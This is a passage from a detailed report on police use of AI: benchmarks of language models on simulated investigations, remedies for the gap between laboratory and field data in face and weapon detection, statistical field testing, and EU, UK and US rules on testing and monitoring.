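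Experienced officers can miss errors like this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave officers reports with planted mistakes, and the officers failed to correct many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers might do better at work, because the exercise had no real consequences and they had no special training, but they might also do worse at the end of a long shift.

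### Investigations in a simulated city

Most tests of language models for investigative work don't resemble that work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. More than 20 raised concerns about invented information, but only one measured how often it occurred in a complete system for investigating public sources. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. The review also describes a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. In a separate test based on analysts' actual work, no model reached an acceptable standard on the complex parts.

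*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulates about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, to create a more realistic test. The program first generates people's activities, then derives phone, bank, vehicle and government records from them. The records include misread number plates and imprecise phone locations. The researchers know what really happened, whereas investigators in a real case often don't.

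Sixteen models each attempted 32 tasks once, with 20 minutes per task. The tasks range from finding the owner of a phone to identifying who fired a gun. Scores run from −1 to 1, with penalties for naming the wrong person and zero for declining to answer. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average, 0.55. It declined to answer 13 tasks and never scored below zero.

The models were good at many routine tasks, and 15 of the 16 correctly identified the person behind a false emergency call. But none found the perpetrator in any of the five tasks about shootings, an explosion and an abduction. In those 80 attempts, they named the wrong suspects 53 times, declined to answer 26 times and left one answer blank. In the school shooting, Claude models tended to pick armed adults who had left the area, although the attacker was a student who died at the scene.

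These results are a strong reason not to let a model name suspects from records alone. They don't show that a detective would have done better, because the researchers didn't test any people and some cases may not have contained enough evidence to solve them. With only one attempt at one example of each task, small differences between models mean little. The test also leaves out interviews, physical evidence and images, and doesn't measure how investigators would use a model's answer.

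The simulation includes assumptions about who commits crimes. In one shooting scenario, the program chooses the attacker from nearby handgun owners who have a criminal case on record. A model that treated gun ownership and past offences as signs of guilt would therefore have an advantage in that scenario, but in a real city it could direct suspicion at many innocent people.

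## Which remedies narrow the gap?

Training on labelled footage from the place where a system will run has produced some of the largest measured gains. Adding synthetic images can improve results further, but they are usually a poor substitute for real footage. Training on deliberately blurred photographs has helped only a little. Most of the evidence comes from research datasets, so it is unclear how much each remedy would improve a system in police use.

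### Synthetic training images

Developers make synthetic images in two main ways. The first is to render them in a game engine, the software that draws the scenes in a video game. In *Real-time gun detection in CCTV* (2020), Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues modelled a college and the streets around it. Virtual people, some carrying guns, walked through the scenes while virtual cameras took pictures. The program traced lines from each camera to each weapon and saved the weapon's position as a label if at least 70% of it was visible.

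The second way is to use a diffusion model. Developers add noise to real photographs and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. *AugGen* (Rahimi, Teney and Marcel, 2025) trained such a model on labelled photographs of about 10,000 people, used it to blend pairs of people, and treated each blend as a new person.

Two other projects used game engines. *MOTSynth* (2021) introduced 768 videos of pedestrians from Grand Theft Auto V, with varied weather and light. For *Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data* (2023), Waite, Feng and colleagues rendered scenes of a gunman in a hospital. The table compares models trained on synthetic images, real images or both, all tested on real images. Each row uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

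| Task | Source | Synthetic only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising low-resolution faces | Rahimi and colleagues | 52.3 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Tracking pedestrians | *MOTSynth* | 54.3 | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Finding guns on campus cameras | Salazar González and colleagues | 0.3–1.2 | 36.6 | 35.5–40.8 |
| Finding people with guns | Waite and colleagues | 0.1–20.1 | 40.1–52.1 | 24.0–60.6 |

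Synthetic images alone did worse than real ones in every row, and they were almost useless for guns. Pedestrians are probably easier to simulate because their shape stays visible at a distance, while a gun may cover only a few pixels.

The real images in the tracking row came from the same cameras as the test images, and a developer may not have such images. In *MOTSynth*, training on synthetic images worked better than training on a general collection of real photographs. One detector's average precision on ordinary streets was 79.0% with synthetic training and 76.7% with real photographs. In very dense crowds, it was 53.9% with synthetic training and 43.7% with real photographs.

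Training on a mix of synthetic and real images often helps, but not always. Of the 42 mixtures Waite and colleagues tested, 36 scored lower than the model trained on the same number of real images and no synthetic ones. These results don't support their claim that training on synthetic images and then real ones "consistently performs better" than training on real images alone. The best mixture raised the score from 52.1 to 60.6, but it was the best of dozens of models tested on only 100 images, so luck may explain part of the gain.

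On the campus cameras, the best mixture reduced false detections on a normal day from 686 to 209 in 20,260 frames. At the same threshold, it also found fewer guns during a mock attack (250 of 1,513, down from 309), so it partly traded false detections for missed guns. Average precision still rose, so the synthetic images helped overall, but only when the training data also included footage from the site.

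Rahimi and colleagues measured how many real face photographs synthetic ones could replace. At a threshold that allowed one false match in a million, a system trained on 160,000 real images accepted 70.4% of same-person pairs. Adding 600,000 synthetic images raised that share to 78.6%, almost the same effect as adding 110,000 real ones. Training on 800,000 real images raised it to 87.1%. But on low-resolution faces, which are closer to police images, adding synthetic images to the 160,000 real ones made no clear difference.

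Other research suggests that synthetic faces are useful when real ones are scarce. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) finds that the best synthetic datasets outperform some real ones but not the largest. In *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026), models trained on a mix of real and synthetic faces were 98.7–98.8% accurate on a standard test, compared with 98.9% for one trained only on real faces. For baggage scanners, *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) reports consistent gains from adding generated images to real ones.

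### How a generator's errors reach the model

A model trained on synthetic images learns the generator's mistakes, because training treats every image as a correct example of its label. If simulated people always hold a gun at arm's length, a detector may miss a gun held against the body. More images from the same generator wouldn't correct this.

Variety in the training data can matter more than quantity. *MOTSynth* compared two synthetic datasets based on the same scripted scenes, one of which had people with more varied clothes, hair and bags. Two of three detectors scored about nine or ten percentage points higher on real streets after training on the more varied dataset, but the third gained only about two.

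Face generators have similar limits. The one that Cuellar and colleagues used to test damaged images was trained on Flickr photographs and produced few Black faces. It also has a setting that controls how far faces can differ from the average, and a low value reduces variety. A police force could generate more Black faces to balance the groups, but the new faces would still be based on the limited range of Black faces in the original photographs.

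Synthetic faces don't automatically protect privacy either. Rahimi and colleagues cite research showing that diffusion models can reproduce images from their training data.

Apila recommends using synthetic faces to choose a first threshold and real images from the intended setting to choose the final one. One threshold it set on synthetic faces did little harm on controlled portraits but rejected 28% of genuine pairs in photographs taken in less controlled conditions. The strictest threshold from the same synthetic dataset rejected 68% of those pairs.

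### Damaging training images on purpose

Developers can also make good images look more like those from a surveillance camera. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, tested a simple version:

1. They took labelled photographs of faces, each 112 pixels wide.
2. They shrank each one to 56 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail.
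3. They trained a small face recognition network on the damaged copies.
4. They tested it on real low-resolution faces, with a database of about 157,000 images.

Mean average precision rose from 52.6% to 54.7%. Shrinking the training images to 28 pixels instead gave the best results on artificially damaged test images but lowered the score on real ones to 49.3%. A developer who tested only on artificial damage would have chosen a setting that made the system worse in use.

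Luevano and colleagues attribute this mainly to the blur, noise and compression marks that real low-resolution images have and shrinking doesn't reproduce. But when they simulated these faults too, the score was 53.7%, slightly below the simpler method's.

Using a larger network trained on more photographs improved accuracy much more than training the small network on damaged images. The small network ranked the right person first in 59.7% of searches, and in 61.4% after training on damaged images. The larger network, whose training photographs did not have this damage, did so in 71.1%. Using AI to sharpen the faces before the search made the larger network less accurate, and further training recovered only part of the loss. Police who sharpen a suspect's photograph should therefore at least search with the original as well.

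Training a model for poor images can also reduce its accuracy on good ones. A model designed only for 32-pixel faces scored 93.5% on a standard test with sharp images, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary version. Training on damaged images did not consistently reduce differences in error rates between ethnic groups.

The most useful distortions to add to training images depend on the camera and the task. *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance* tested noise, blur, darkness, shrinking and blocked views, and found that random black and white dots harmed the gun detector most. But a particular camera may rarely produce such dots, so it is better to examine its footage before adding them to training images.

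### Learning from unlabelled field images

Domain adaptation uses images from the new setting to adjust a model, often without labels. A police force or airport can supply such images more easily than labelled ones, because nobody has to mark every object. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, used the following procedure to adapt a detector to a new X-ray scanner:

1. Train the detector on labelled images from the old scanner, with random changes to make it less dependent on their exact appearance.
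2. Make two copies, called the teacher and the student.
3. Give the teacher a lightly altered image from the new scanner, and give the student a heavily altered version of the same image.
4. Adjust the student so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's, while continuing to train it on labelled images from the old scanner.
5. Update the teacher gradually, using a running average of the student's settings.

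Heidari and colleagues tested this on EDS, the X-ray dataset from three scanners described earlier. Across the six possible transfers between scanners, mean average precision rose from 40.2% to 56.4%. Average precision rose from 16.5% to 41.4% for knives but fell from 85% to 77% for umbrellas.

The unlabelled images may not explain the whole gain, because the adapted detector also had stronger training on the old scanner's images than the basic detector did. The choice of network mattered too. The adapted detector averaged about 73% with a newer network, but Heidari and colleagues don't report how that network performed without adaptation.

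The method can also pass on errors. If the teacher model misses most knives on the new scanner, the student model learns to miss them too. A police force still needs some labelled field images to check whether adaptation has helped.

Another difficulty is that almost no passengers at real checkpoints carry weapons. A detector trained on staged bags with weapons and real bags without them could learn to recognise the source of the image instead of the weapon. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (2020) addressed this by assuming that images of ordinary passengers' bags contained no threats, and reported better detection. The assumption is reasonable for most bags, but any weapon that nobody had noticed would be treated as a harmless object in training.

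Adapting a detector to a scanner also doesn't stop people from trying to deceive it. Hossain and colleagues describe X-Adv, a method for designing solid objects that confuse X-ray detectors.

### Labelling a small sample from the site

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of labelled examples. The campus gun tests show how much local footage can help. Salazar González and colleagues recorded a mock attack at the University of Seville and labelled 4,118 frames from two cameras. The frames came from only about 34 minutes of footage and contained 998 visible weapons. They tested on footage from a third camera, at an entrance with more uneven lighting.

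A detector trained on 2,700 general pictures of guns had an average precision of 11.2% on the new camera. Adding the campus footage to the training data raised this to 36.6%. But all three cameras recorded the same mock attack, so the gain might be smaller with different people and weapons. Even the improved detector found only about a fifth of the weapons at a strict threshold.

Training a system on local data can make it worse elsewhere. On general pictures of guns, the detector trained only on campus footage scored 3.4%, compared with 88.1% for the one trained on general pictures and 90.7% for the one trained on both. Fine-tuning without general examples can erase much of what a model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers should therefore keep general examples in the training data and test the new model on old sites as well as the new one.

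Gains also depend on the model. In *MOTSynth*'s tests on dense crowds, fine-tuning on real footage raised one tracker's score from 43.7 to 56.5, but another's only from 39.7 to 41.9.

Radio transcription is the clearest success with police data, where further training on real recordings brought systems close to human accuracy. Violence detection has no comparable result. Hamburg's second trial on Hansaplatz could provide one if the police published error rates from before and after local training.

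The number of labelled examples needed varies by site, so a force could label a few hundred, measure the improvement on separate footage, and continue until more labels made little difference. The training and test footage should come from different days, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

### Training without moving the data

Data repositories and new legal powers can give developers access to police data. With federated learning, the data stay with the police and the model travels instead. A central server sends a model to each force, which trains it on its own computers and returns the changed settings. The server combines them, often as an average weighted by the amount of data:

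w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here w stands for the combined model's settings, wₖ for the settings from force k, nₖ for that force's number of examples, and n for the total number of examples. The server then sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

If three forces have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 clips, their settings get weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The combined model may therefore work poorly for the smallest force if its streets or cameras are unusual. That force could fine-tune the model afterwards.

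Federated learning still needs labelled data. If one force labels a push as violence and another doesn't, the combined model learns from contradictory examples. The settings that forces return can also reveal information about the training data, so forces may need to add noise to them or encrypt them, which can reduce accuracy or slow training.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* states that LAGO, the EU data-sharing project, has used federated learning in work on catastrophic forgetting, but gives no accuracy results. A convincing test would compare a federated model with one trained on a single force's data and, where the law permits, one trained on all the forces' pooled data. No published study makes this comparison on operational police data.

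### How many error-free tests are enough?

Whichever remedy a force chooses, it needs to test the resulting system locally before use. Suppose it wants to show that live face recognition wrongly flags fewer than one passer-by in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alerts in n independent passes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this probability 5%. For small p, the solution is approximately

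p = 3 / n

By the "rule of three", the force needs about 30,000 passes without a false alert to show a false-alert rate below one in 10,000. If there is one false alert, it needs about 47,000 passes in total, and if there are two, about 63,000.

A good system can fail such a test by chance. If its true error rate were one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 passes without an error. At one in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. The force should therefore plan for a longer test unless it expects the system to be much better than required.

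The passes also have to be independent. Suppose 300 volunteers each walk past 100 times. That gives 30,000 passes, but they capture the differences between only 300 people. If 1% of the public look enough like someone on the watchlist to trigger an alert every time, there is about a 5% chance that none of the volunteers does. The test could then finish without an error even though the true rate is one in 100.

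In practice, repeated walks provide some new information because light, angle and crowding change. A common correction is

effective number of passes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of walks per person and ρ measures how similar the results of one person's walks are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The National Physical Laboratory recorded almost 4,000 passes by about 400 volunteers. If ρ were 0.3, these would be worth about 1,100 independent passes.

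An ordinary crowd can supply many more people for measuring false alerts, because testers only need to check the alerts, not identify everyone who walks past. Measuring misses still requires known people on the watchlist.

Testing with a longer watchlist can also reduce the number of passes needed. False alert rates rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so a force that tested with a list ten times as long as its real one would only need to show a rate below one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 error-free passes. However, the extra images should resemble the real watchlist, because a list of much older people, for example, would produce fewer false matches to a young crowd.

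Even a large test applies only to the conditions it covers, so 30,000 passes in sunshine provide little evidence about how the system performs in rain. To show the same limit separately for six demographic groups, the force would need 30,000 error-free passes for each group, or 180,000 in total.

### Checking the system after deployment

A system that does well in a local test can become less accurate later because cameras, software and people's behaviour change. Drift detection compares recent inputs with those from the original test to find such changes. A program might track brightness, blur, the size of faces or the distribution of match scores, and warn staff when these differ too much from the test.

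Drift detection could have helped in Cardiff, where replacement cameras recorded smaller faces and recognition fell. A program that tracked the distance between people's eyes in the images could have warned operators during the deployment. But drift detection doesn't measure accuracy. New street lights could change every image without causing errors, and a fall in alerts could mean either more misses or fewer wanted people passing the cameras.

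Seeded tests are a more direct check, because staff secretly add cases whose answers they know. They can send colleagues on a test watchlist past a camera, or add solved cases to a batch of photo searches. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their staff. This doesn't test the scanner itself, so security staff should sometimes send through a bag containing a real test object.

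Staff also need to label a random sample of ordinary cases, including those without an alert. Otherwise they can correct false alerts but will never discover most of the cases the system missed. A modest sample is enough to estimate how often common errors occur. If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen sentences from different transcripts and find errors in 40, the error rate is about 10%, with a margin of three percentage points.

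Missed events are much harder to estimate when the events are rare. On the hypothetical street camera described earlier, about 16,900 five-second clips a day trigger no alert, and one of them contains violence. If reviewers checked 1,000 of these clips and found no violence, the number of missed clips could still be as high as about 50 a day, by the rule of three.

Reviewers can improve the estimate by checking more clips with scores just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 such clips a month include 20 violent ones. Among 1,000 chosen at random, reviewers should find about four. Each clip they check represents five, so finding four gives an estimate of 20. They would still need to sample the low-scoring clips, because the detector may give very low scores to some kinds of violence. Emergency calls and hospital records could help them find these cases.

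Interpreting the results requires good records. Lin and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, recommend specifying what an evaluation measures, how often an error could have occurred, the conditions of use and how the data were recorded. For live face recognition, this would mean recording the number of times people passed the camera, the weather, the threshold, the watchlist and the software version. If a force changes its definition of a correct alert, it shouldn't compare the new figures directly with the old ones.

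When a supplier updates the software, the force can also use the labelled sample to compare the old and new versions before it switches. It should withhold some of the cases from the supplier and add new ones regularly, because a developer who repeatedly adjusts a system to the same test can improve its score without improving its accuracy in operational use.

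## What do laws and standards require before and after deployment?

Few rules require police to test an AI system with the cameras, locations and people involved in its actual use. Washington State has such a rule for face recognition. The EU's AI Act requires suitable data and continued monitoring, but most of its duties for police systems won't apply until December 2027, and none of them requires a field test. By mid-November 2026, Britain had announced plans for a new law but had not put a bill before Parliament.

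### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys face recognition is a deployer, while one that builds its own software, as Baden-Württemberg's law now allows, can be both.

The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes software that identifies people at a distance and police tools that assess the reliability of evidence. It doesn't name violence detectors, weapon detectors, gunshot sensors or transcription. A violence detector might still count as an emotion recognition system. The Act defines this as a system that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus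 on AI* (2026). But a supplier could argue that its software only recognises movements, such as kicks, and doesn't infer intentions.

Five articles matter most for the difference between laboratory and operational data:

| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers must train and test on data suited to the setting of use | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | Providers must achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
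| 26 | Deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 60 | Providers must follow safeguards if they test in real-world conditions before sale | 2 August 2026 |
| 72 | Providers must monitor performance after sale | 2 August 2026 |

All five were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the first three because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet.

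The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after December 2027, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A model counts as already on the market once its supplier has sold the first unit. A police force could therefore buy an unchanged older model in 2029 and install it in a new town with different cameras, and the system still wouldn't have to comply until August 2030. Such a move can greatly reduce accuracy without changing the system's design.

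### Suitable data and declared accuracy

Article 10 of the EU AI Act addresses distribution shift most directly. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) summarises it as requiring training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, according to the text reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX.

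For Mannheim's violence detector, films of police officers acting out violence on the city's streets should satisfy the geographical part of the requirement, but they may not satisfy the behavioural part if the officers hit one another more gently than people do in real fights.

However, Article 10 requires this only as far as the system's intended purpose demands, and the provider defines that purpose in its instructions and sales material. A provider that promises good results on any European street needs much more varied data than one that limits its product to well-lit station entrances. The Act also defines test data as data for checking performance before a system goes on sale, when the provider may not know which towns will buy it.

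Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but gives no figure. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this, and Article 13 adds that they must describe known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy. This should help buyers. For example, a police force could learn that a supplier measured its 89% accuracy on sunny days, but the supplier can tell the force how accurate the system is at night only if it has tested it then.

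Checking for bias requires data about ethnicity and other sensitive characteristics. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. They must not pass the data to anyone else, which could make it difficult for a police force to send labelled images to an independent laboratory. The article doesn't require deployers to check for bias.

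### Monitoring after sale

Under Article 26, police will have to assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they find a serious risk. They must also make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. A force that chooses where to put its cameras would presumably break this rule if it mounted them too high for the software to detect faces. For photo searches, the article forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone, and requires annual reports on use.

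Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how its system performs throughout its life. This could give providers the operational evidence they usually lack, but both articles exempt the police's "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exemption protects investigations, but it could also keep the most useful errors from the provider, because recordings of missed attacks and wrong matches are often part of a case file.

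The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by September 2027, but it no longer has to impose a standard plan. Suppliers can adapt their plans to their products, but if each counts errors differently, buyers won't be able to compare the products. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to look for missed events, for example by sending known volunteers past a camera.

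### Testing on the public

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, but leaves real-world tests optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a provider that chooses to run one must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more.

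Six months is long enough to count false alerts but may be too short to measure missed violence. At the rate Mannheim's officers recorded in 2023, four cameras would film about six suspected crimes in that time. Even if the software detected all six, it could plausibly miss up to 39% of such crimes in the long run.

People who take part in a test must normally give informed consent. The police are exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible, as it would on a busy square. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 141* adds that consent to a test is separate from consent under data protection law, so the police still need a legal basis for processing the data.

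The ban on negative effects is a strong protection if it covers passers-by. An officer who stopped an innocent person because of a test alert would break it, so police would have to run the software without acting on its results. But the Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in a test, and it isn't clear whether walking past a camera counts as participating.

Deleting the data protects privacy but prevents anyone from repeating the test. The National Physical Laboratory could evaluate Corsight's software in 2026 only because it still had the videos from 2022. Providers also register police tests in a non-public part of the EU database, and they must report the final results to the authority but don't have to publish them.

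Article 60 also covers only tests before a product goes on sale. A force that tries out a product other forces already use is an ordinary deployer, even if it calls the project a trial. The article doesn't override the Act's restrictions on police use of live face recognition in public places, which have applied since February 2025.

### Britain's planned watchdog

British police have a duty to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges didn't prescribe a particular test.

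On 4 November 2026 the government announced a wider framework. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules, and a statutory code will set standards for all forces.

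The announcement gives no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify whether tests must use police cameras and images. A laboratory test on sharp photographs could satisfy it as worded. The Home Office already describes its new photo-search algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027, as "highly accurate and without bias". But the National Physical Laboratory's results support that claim only at some thresholds and on good photographs.

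The watchdog and the code both depend on legislation. The government's response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The framework will also cover other public bodies.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and one of the existing overseers, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces. But he asked who would decide whether a technology works well enough, how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The question about standards is especially important because the watchdog can't enforce a testing standard until one exists.

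### Rules in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use and monitoring it afterwards. The category includes many law-enforcement uses. Agencies can grant waivers and exempt limited pilot projects, and the memorandum doesn't bind state or local police, who make most American arrests.

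Federal guidance on live face recognition is more specific but voluntary. *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from OSAC, a forensic standards organisation that NIST administers, recommends testing under realistic operating conditions, partly because camera placement matters so much. If software needs 80 pixels between a person's eyes, which are about 64 millimetres apart, a camera that produces images 1,920 pixels wide can cover an area only about 1.5 metres wide.

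Two states have gone further:

- **Washington** passed a law in 2020 that requires state and local agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before they use it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice. Suppliers must also let independent testers check accuracy and differences between groups. Agencies have to explain how they will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%.
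- **Virginia** passed a law in 2022 that requires police to use an algorithm with at least 98% true positives in a NIST test on relevant data, and with little variation between demographic groups.

Virginia's rule is easy to check and excludes weak products, but NIST tests the algorithm, not a police department's own images, threshold or reviewers. Washington's rule addresses those conditions, although it doesn't specify how many people a test should include or what result would pass. Its 1% figure is also too lenient for a crowd, because a camera that scanned 10,000 people at that rate of false alerts would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

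### What technical standards add

ISO/IEC 19795, the biometric testing standard described earlier, explains how to design a test and report errors. A part published in 2024 covers differences in performance between demographic groups. The standard makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

According to OSAC's guidance, many systems count the faces they detect, and a force may use that count to calculate its rate of false alerts. But the count can be wrong, because the software can count someone twice if another person briefly blocks the camera's view, and it doesn't count faces it never detects. Some systems also log the first score above the threshold instead of a person's highest score, so a force can't use the log to work out which alerts a stricter threshold would have removed.

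The requirements are stricter for courtroom evidence. Since October 2023, a statutory code in England and Wales has required forensic units to show that their methods are fit for purpose before relying on them in cases. The test material should represent the casework, much as experts recommend for voice comparison. But a live face recognition alert is normally a lead for officers and not forensic evidence, so police can act on it without such validation.

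Police have no comparable, widely used standard for testing violence detectors, gunshot sensors or language models that write reports. The lack of one helps explain why Hamburg's officers had no clear definition of a relevant alert and why New York's contract could count every gunshot alert as a success.

European standards are late as well. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for the Act, on how providers manage quality. The others, which would help define "appropriate" accuracy and "representative" data, were still in development.

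### Should field tests be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory field tests is that laboratory tests can't reveal many of the errors that matter, such as those caused by the replacement cameras in Cardiff. Without a proper test, police learn how a system performs while already acting on its alerts, and they don't count its misses.

Testing on real crowds is also the only practical way to measure rare false alerts. OSAC considers it almost impracticable to measure them with volunteers alone, whereas two average deployments by London's Metropolitan Police in 2026 scanned more than 30,000 faces.

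The main argument against such tests is that they use the public as subjects. People walking to work haven't agreed to help a company check its product, and they may not be able to avoid the area. If officers respond to alerts, a faulty system can lead to someone being searched or held at gunpoint. Even if nobody responds, the cameras scan everyone, which is an intrusion whether or not the software works.

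Trials can also become permanent whatever their results. Hamburg and France both continued their trials of video analysis despite poor or mixed findings. A legal duty to run trials could make this worse by giving police a reason to install cameras.

Compulsory tests could also reduce accuracy. If every software update needed a new trial, a force might keep an old version for longer. NEC's newer software missed far fewer people than its earlier versions, so delay could mean more missed suspects. Small forces might also be unable to afford a good test, and a poor test could give them false confidence.

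These objections apply more strongly to testing with live alerts than to testing on site. A force could first require good laboratory results, then record consenting volunteers at the site to measure misses. To measure false alerts, it could load a watchlist of other volunteers who are similar to the people on the real watchlist and known to be somewhere else that day. Every alert for a passer-by would then be wrong, so nobody would need to stop or identify anyone.

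This method would still scan the public without consent, so a law that required it should also limit the number of sites and make police delete data on passers-by. The law should set the pass mark and the end date before the test begins, and require police to publish the results and remove the system if it fails. For minor updates, police could test the new version on the volunteers' recordings instead of repeating the street test.

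The same approach works less well for violence detectors, because volunteers would have to act out the attacks. Police could instead use the method suggested for Mannheim and compare hidden alerts with the incidents that officers notice on existing cameras. This would take longer, but it would add no cameras, and no one would be stopped because of an unproven alert.
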